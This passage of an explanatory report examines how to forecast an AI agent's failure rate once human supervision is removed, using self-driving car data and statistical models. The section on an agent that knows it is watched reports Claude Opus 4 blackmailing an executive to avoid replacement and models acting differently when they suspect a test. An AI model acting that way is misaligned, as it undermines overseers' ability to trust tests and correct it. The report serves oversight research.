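If a system changes gradually, an analyst can model the change instead of choosing a cut-off date. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, did this for California's disengagement reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Recurrent-event models describe events that can happen repeatedly to the same unit, in this case a car. Hong and colleagues model the rate for car i on day t as

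λᵢ(t) = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t),

where xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drove that day and λ₀(t) is the number of disengagements per 1,000 miles, which can rise or fall over time.

| Manufacturer | Disengagements | Miles | Average per 1,000 miles | Fitted rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 2.71 million | 0.08 | 0.1 to 0.05 |
| Cruise | 154 | 1.28 million | 0.12 | 0.2 to 0.05 |
| Pony AI | 43 | 191,000 | 0.23 | 10 to 0.1 |
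| Zoox | 58 | 98,000 | 0.59 | 0.6 throughout |

Pony AI's average rate is more than twice its final rate, so the average poorly describes the cars at the end of the period. However, the company's hundredfold improvement is less certain than it looks, because all the events in roughly the first 200 days came from two cars that drove very little.

Hong and colleagues also tested whether some cars had higher event rates than others. They multiplied each car's rate by its own random factor, called a frailty, with an average of 1. If the frailties vary, events concentrate in some cars and the total count is less certain. They found no significant variation for any of the four manufacturers. A company could use the same test to check whether an agent's failure rate varies across codebases or customers.

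Hong and colleagues interpret the falling rates as evidence that the cars became more reliable. Zhao and colleagues argue that the disengagement rate is not a safety indicator. Like California's manufacturers, they note that some takeovers have little to do with danger. Drivers also overlook dangerous situations that happen to end well. And as a car improves, its driver may pay less attention or trust it more, and so may take over in a smaller share of dangerous situations. In that case, the takeover rate falls faster than the danger does. A manufacturer judged by this rate also has an incentive to reduce takeovers instead of danger.

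They also object to extrapolating the trend. Even if most updates improve a car, the latest one may have made it much worse, and a model fitted to past events won't reflect this until new failures occur. Zhao and colleagues still consider such models useful for planning tests. They suggest that a model's prediction could also serve as the initial belief for conservative Bayesian inference, if analysts first removed the unnecessary takeovers from the data and added the dangerous situations that drivers missed.

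### Errors that cluster

An agent's mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) describe a coding session in which the agent tried to read a script from the wrong location, and three minutes later wrongly reported that a set-up step was missing. They tested whether knowing about earlier errors helps predict later ones.

In a Hawkes model, each error temporarily raises the rate of further errors. A Hawkes model fitted to 85 coding sessions and tested on 78 others predicted the timing of errors better than an otherwise identical model that ignored earlier errors. The gain in log-likelihood was 10.0 (90% interval 3.0 to 17.6), which makes the observed timing about 1.2 times as likely per error.

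The 78 test sessions contained 52 errors. Of these sessions, 49 had no errors, 21 had one each, and the remaining eight had 31 in total. If the errors had been spread at random over sessions of equal length, about 40 sessions would have had none. Yan and colleagues found a similar pattern in a benchmark of 950 agent runs, where 270 decisions involved a technical failure, such as a malformed command. These failures occurred in 159 runs, 53 of which had more than one.

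The evidence from the coding sessions is tentative. The error labels are provisional, and the researchers explored the data before choosing this test. In an earlier test on 26 sessions, the gain in predicting timing was 1.9, and its 95% interval included zero. Yan and colleagues also note that some tasks may be harder than others, which would produce clusters of errors even if no error caused another.

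Under either explanation, treating clustered failures as independent makes an estimate look too precise. Suppose six faulty codebases each caused four of the company's 24 failures. The company then has six independent events, and the range for the unsupervised rate widens from 0.97%–2.15% to about 0.65%–3.2%. Clustering also weakens the rule of three. If an unsupervised agent's failures come in groups of four, N clean runs limit the rate of groups to 3/N, so the limit on the failure rate is 12/N. A supervised log may also understate the clustering, because a takeover hides any later errors in the same run.

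The company can allow for clustering by resampling whole groups of runs. It would draw codebases at random, allowing repeats, and recalculate the failure rate from all the runs on those codebases. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the estimate varies. Yan and colleagues resampled whole tasks this way to calculate their intervals for the coding sessions. The method needs a reasonable number of groups. If all 10,000 runs came from three codebases, the company would have little evidence about how the agent would perform on a fourth.

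## Does the estimate still hold once supervision is removed?

The invented company's 1.44% is an estimate of how often the same agent would have failed on the same work without overseers. If the company removes its overseers in January, the agent's tasks in February will probably be different. The developer may also update the software, and the agent may behave differently when nobody is watching.

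### What changes along with the interventions

Claude Code users rely more on auto-approve as they gain experience, and people may delegate different tasks once they stop supervising an agent. A user who doesn't have to watch the agent can give it a four-hour job overnight, or a job they couldn't have checked anyway. Both kinds of job would probably raise the failure rate.

Users might write fuller instructions without supervision, though, because they know they can't supply missing context halfway through. If fuller instructions prevented 30 of the 120 failures that the company's overseers used to avert, the unsupervised rate would be 1.14%. A replay of the old runs would not show this improvement, because it would use the old instructions.

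Companies also tend to remove supervision when they think a new version is good enough. Waymo starts with a trained operator in each new location and goes driverless only after it judges the system ready there. Many of the supervised miles therefore come from earlier, less mature software, and a forecast based on them could overestimate the failure rate. But the latest update may have introduced faults that weren't present during the supervised miles.

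Some supervision usually remains, so the crash rate of driverless cars is not quite an unsupervised failure rate. Waymo's driverless cars can request information from a remote employee in unusual situations, and California requires remote supervision when a company tests cars with nobody at the wheel.

### Reweighting to a new mix of tasks

If only the mix of tasks changes, an analyst can correct for it by reweighting. Applying an estimate from one setting to another in this way is called transport. The analyst divides the work into groups, estimates the unsupervised failure rate in each, and averages those rates using each group's share of the new work:

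new rate = Σ (share of group g in the new work) × (unsupervised failure rate in group g).

Suppose replays show that 126 of the company's 1,000 production runs would have failed without supervision, as would 18 of the other 9,000 runs. Suppose also that users triple the share of production work once the overseers are gone.

| | Unsupervised failure rate | Share of work before | Share of work after |
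|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 12.6% | 10% | 30% |
| Other | 0.2% | 90% | 70% |
| Overall failure rate | | 1.44% | 3.92% |

The new rate is 0.3 × 12.6% + 0.7 × 0.2% = 3.92%, nearly three times the old one, although the agent is no worse at either kind of work.

Reweighting doesn't remove the bias that supervision introduces. The observed failure rates were 1.4% in production and 0.11% elsewhere, and reweighting them would give a forecast of only 0.50%.

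The method also assumes that the work within each group stays the same. If a user switches from requesting one-line configuration changes to requesting database migrations, they are still in the production group, but the 12.6% may no longer apply. If users start asking the agent to make payments, which it never did under supervision, the company has no failure rate for payments to put into the formula.

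Waymo uses reweighting to compare its cars with human drivers. Crash rates differ between parts of a city, so Waymo weights the human rate in each area by the share of its own driving there. It can't reweight by time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The comparison also doesn't cover heavy snow, because the cities where Waymo operates get hardly any.

Waymo's figures also show how hard it is to forecast performance in a new place. Its driverless cars had 0.56 crashes with a reported injury per million miles in Phoenix. The human rate was 1.95 in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. An analyst who assumed that the cars' rate would rise in the same proportion would have forecast 0.56 × 6.71/1.95, or 1.9 per million miles, for San Francisco. The actual rate was 0.67. For Los Angeles, the same method would have given 0.72, and the actual rate was 0.86. Some of the gap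 may come from differences in how people report crashes, but streets that are harder for people are not necessarily harder for the software.

### An agent that knows it is being watched

Reweighting changes each group's share of the runs but keeps the failure rate within each group the same. If the agent takes more risks when nobody is watching, those rates change, and the supervised runs contain no evidence of the new ones. In the example, if both rates rose by half, the overall rate would be 5.88% instead of 3.92%.

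Such a change can happen without any intent to deceive. An agent that expects a permission prompt may propose a doubtful command, assuming the user will refuse it if it is wrong, but without the prompt the command runs.

Most of the evidence on whether the estimate still holds comes from tests in which researchers look for signs that a model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model voiced such suspicions in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute's *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned this possibility unprompted less often than Sonnet 4.5. When asked, however, both models could tell tests from real use, so a model that doesn't mention a test may still be able to recognise one.

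A model that suspects it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. The institute found no confirmed case of either model sabotaging the research it was helping with. But in some tests, suspicion and conduct were closely related. For *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Anthropic put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced, and asked it to consider first whether the situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded it was being tested.

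This doesn't prove that suspicion caused the better behaviour, since the same reasoning could have led to both. Anthropic came closer to a causal test with Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing patterns inside the model that were associated with recognising a test. In some cases the model then misbehaved more often, though the suppression may have had other effects too.

An analyst could try to correct for an agent's suspicion that it is being tested by reweighting the test runs. Suppose the agent voices suspicion in 80% of runs, and misbehaves in 1% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall misbehavior rate in testing is 1.8%, but if real work never arouses suspicion, 5% is a better forecast. This works only if the agent's statements reliably show whether it suspects a test, and if the two sets of runs are otherwise alike. It also requires some runs in which the agent doesn't suspect a test.

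Being tested is also different from being supervised, since a coding agent whose user approves each command may have no doubt that the work is real. The test results are a reason to doubt that behaviour stays the same without supervision, but the company can't use them to calculate a correction to its 1.44% figure.

### San Francisco with and without safety drivers

A more direct check is to compare the same system with and without a supervisor. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compiles crash rates for self-driving cars in San Francisco. The supervised figures cover roughly 2020 to 2022, and the driverless figures cover March 2022 to August 2023.

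| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety driver aboard, four companies | 9.21 million | 145 | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 0.99 million | 14 | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless, unpaid rides | 0.46 million | 27 | 58.6 |
| Cruise, driverless, paid rides | 0.27 million | 17 | 63.9 |

The supervised crash rate would have been about right as a forecast for Waymo and too low by a factor of almost four for Cruise. But that rate pools Waymo, Cruise, Lyft and Zoox, whose software was at different stages, so it isn't a forecast for either company. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Cruise's safety drivers had been preventing three-quarters of its crashes, or that Waymo's had prevented none. Separate supervised rates for Waymo and Cruise would have been much more informative.

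The periods also differ, and the early supervised miles include some driven during the pandemic, when streets were quiet. Waymo had only 14 crashes, so its long-run rate could have been anywhere from about 8 to 24 crashes per million miles.

In 26 of the 145 supervised crashes, the driver took over just before the crash. Chen and Shladover counted these as software failures, which is sensible, although the takeover might have caused a few of them.

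### Insurance claims

*Comparative safety performance of autonomous and human drivers* (Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues), a collaboration between Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, used liability insurance claims instead of crash reports. It separated driving with a safety driver from driving without one. According to Waymo (2023), the driverless cars covered 3.8 million miles in San Francisco and Phoenix without an injury claim. They had 0.78 property damage claims per million miles, or about three in total.

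The car news site EVMagz reports that injury claims were more frequent with a safety monitor aboard. Even if this is true, it is only weak evidence that removing the monitor made the cars safer. By the rule of three, no claims in 3.8 million driverless miles is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.79 per million miles, so the driverless rate could have been higher than the supervised rate unless the supervised rate was above 0.79.

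The driving was also different. Since Waymo sends cars out with an operator first, the supervised miles include earlier software and places where it wasn't yet ready to go driverless. The published driverless rate also combines two very different cities, a weakness that Chen and Shladover noted too. If the supervised miles had a different mix of those cities, the claim rates would differ even if the operator had no effect.

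### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in 2025 with an employee in each car as a safety monitor, and began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted 24 crashes for the driverless period in reports to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

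| | Miles | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| With monitors, to mid-January 2026 | about 800,000 | 14 | 17.5 |
| Without monitors, to September 2026 | nearly 2 million | 24 | about 12 |

On these figures, the crash rate fell by about 30% after the monitors left, but allowing for chance, the driverless rate could be anywhere from about a third of the monitored rate to a third above it. The monitored rate is also uncertain because Motorhead's count of crashes with monitors aboard is 19, five more than the count used here, and it isn't clear over how many miles the extra five occurred. If all five happened in the same 800,000 miles, the monitored rate was 24 crashes per million miles.

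Nobody outside Tesla can correct the monitored rate for the crashes that monitors prevented. The monitors kept a finger on a kill switch, but there are no data on how often they prevented a crash, according to Electrek, a news site that covers electric cars. The software and the area may also have changed between the two periods.

People also sometimes drive Tesla's cars remotely. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving, three of them after the monitors began to leave. In four of the five, the operator took control after the car had stopped or could not continue. An analyst has to decide whether to count these as failures of the software, the remote operator or both.

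The definition of a crash matters too. In July 2026, Tesla's head of AI said that the driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead's count includes three driverless crashes in May and three in June, so Tesla evidently didn't consider those notable. Six crashes in 380,000 miles would be about 16 per million miles.

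Comparing supervised and unsupervised crashes can be misleading when the supervised cars do different work, as with Tesla's newer vehicle, the Cybercab. It crashed eight times in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* adds that four of the crashes happened in driverless service, at no more than about 8 kilometres per hour. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during high-speed trials with a test driver aboard. This is probably because Tesla puts a driver in the car for its most dangerous tests, rather than because test drivers cause injuries.

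### Waymo's driverless record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, which the company calls rider-only miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) puts the total six months earlier at 170.7 million.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
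| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

Most of this research pools miles from all of Waymo's software versions, and Waymo explains that dividing them more finely would make the results less certain. The averages therefore don't show how the current version performs, although recent miles make up a large share of the total.

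Independent researchers have reached a similar conclusion. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is a July 2026 preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by insurers. The researchers read 736 crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024 and kept the 159 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police, since human drivers don't report most minor bumps. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The human rate in the same areas was 4.06, so Waymo's was 68% lower. Waymo's rate ranged from 76% below the human rate in Phoenix to 3% above it in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

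These comparisons are good evidence about whether the cars are safer than human drivers, but they don't test a forecast made from supervised miles. Suppose one analyst had used supervised driving to forecast 2 injury crashes per million driverless miles, and another had forecast 0.2. The actual rate was 0.67, so both would have been wrong by a factor of about three, yet both would have correctly predicted that Waymo would do better than the human rate of 3.77.

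IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 25 of Waymo's 89 police-reportable crashes happened under supervision. Waymo's published mileage covers only driverless operation, so Teoh and colleagues could not calculate a supervised crash rate to compare with the driverless one. They recommend that the federal government require companies to report both supervised and driverless mileage, by month and location.

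Safety drivers may mainly prevent crashes in which the automated car hits something. The automated car struck the other vehicle or object in 11 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes (17%), but in only 1 of the 41 crashes with a driver aboard (2%). One would expect this pattern, since a safety driver can do little when another vehicle hits the car.

These counts can be turned into a catch rate if we assume that safety drivers never prevent the other kinds of crash, and that those crashes happen equally often per mile with and without a driver. The number of other crashes can then stand in for the missing mileage. There were 11 striking crashes and 53 others without a driver, compared with 1 striking crash and 40 others with one, which would imply that drivers prevented 88% of striking crashes. But Teoh and colleagues list another 12 crashes in cars that had both a driver and a remote operator,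 including three in which the automated car was the striking vehicle. Including these 12 lowers the estimate to 61%, and the range that chance allows then includes zero. The crashes with a driver aboard also come from several companies, not just Waymo.

### Has anyone tested a forecast?

Waymo's 2020 study allows a very small test of the estimate. Schwall and colleagues estimated 7.5 contacts per million miles without an operator, including the simulated contacts, compared with 3.1 under supervision. The study also covered 65,000 driverless miles, over which the expected number of contacts is 0.49 at the higher rate and 0.20 at the lower. There was one contact. The chance of at least one was 39% at the higher rate and 18% at the lower, so the result hardly favours either rate.

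The later driverless record is long enough for a proper test, but no published study appears to have compared a forecast from supervised miles with the driverless rate that followed. The 7.5 from Schwall and colleagues is not directly comparable with Waymo's later 0.67. The first figure includes every contact involving cars that ran the 2019 software around Phoenix, while the second includes only crashes with a reported injury, in five metropolitan areas and across many software versions. A fair test would use the same crash definition, software version and streets for both the forecast and the driverless rate, and the company would have to publish its forecast before removing the driver.

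The invented company could run such a test on a small scale. Before removing its overseers, it could write down a forecast of the failure rate for its less dangerous work, then leave 1,000 randomly chosen runs of that kind unsupervised. If the forecast were 1.44%, the company would expect about 14 failures. If the observed rate of 0.24% were right instead, it would expect two or three, so 1,000 runs would nearly always be enough to tell the two rates apart. They would be too few to detect a small change in the agent's behaviour, such as one that raised the failure rate from 1.44% to 1.6%. The company should also repeat the test after a few months, because users will take time to change what they delegate.
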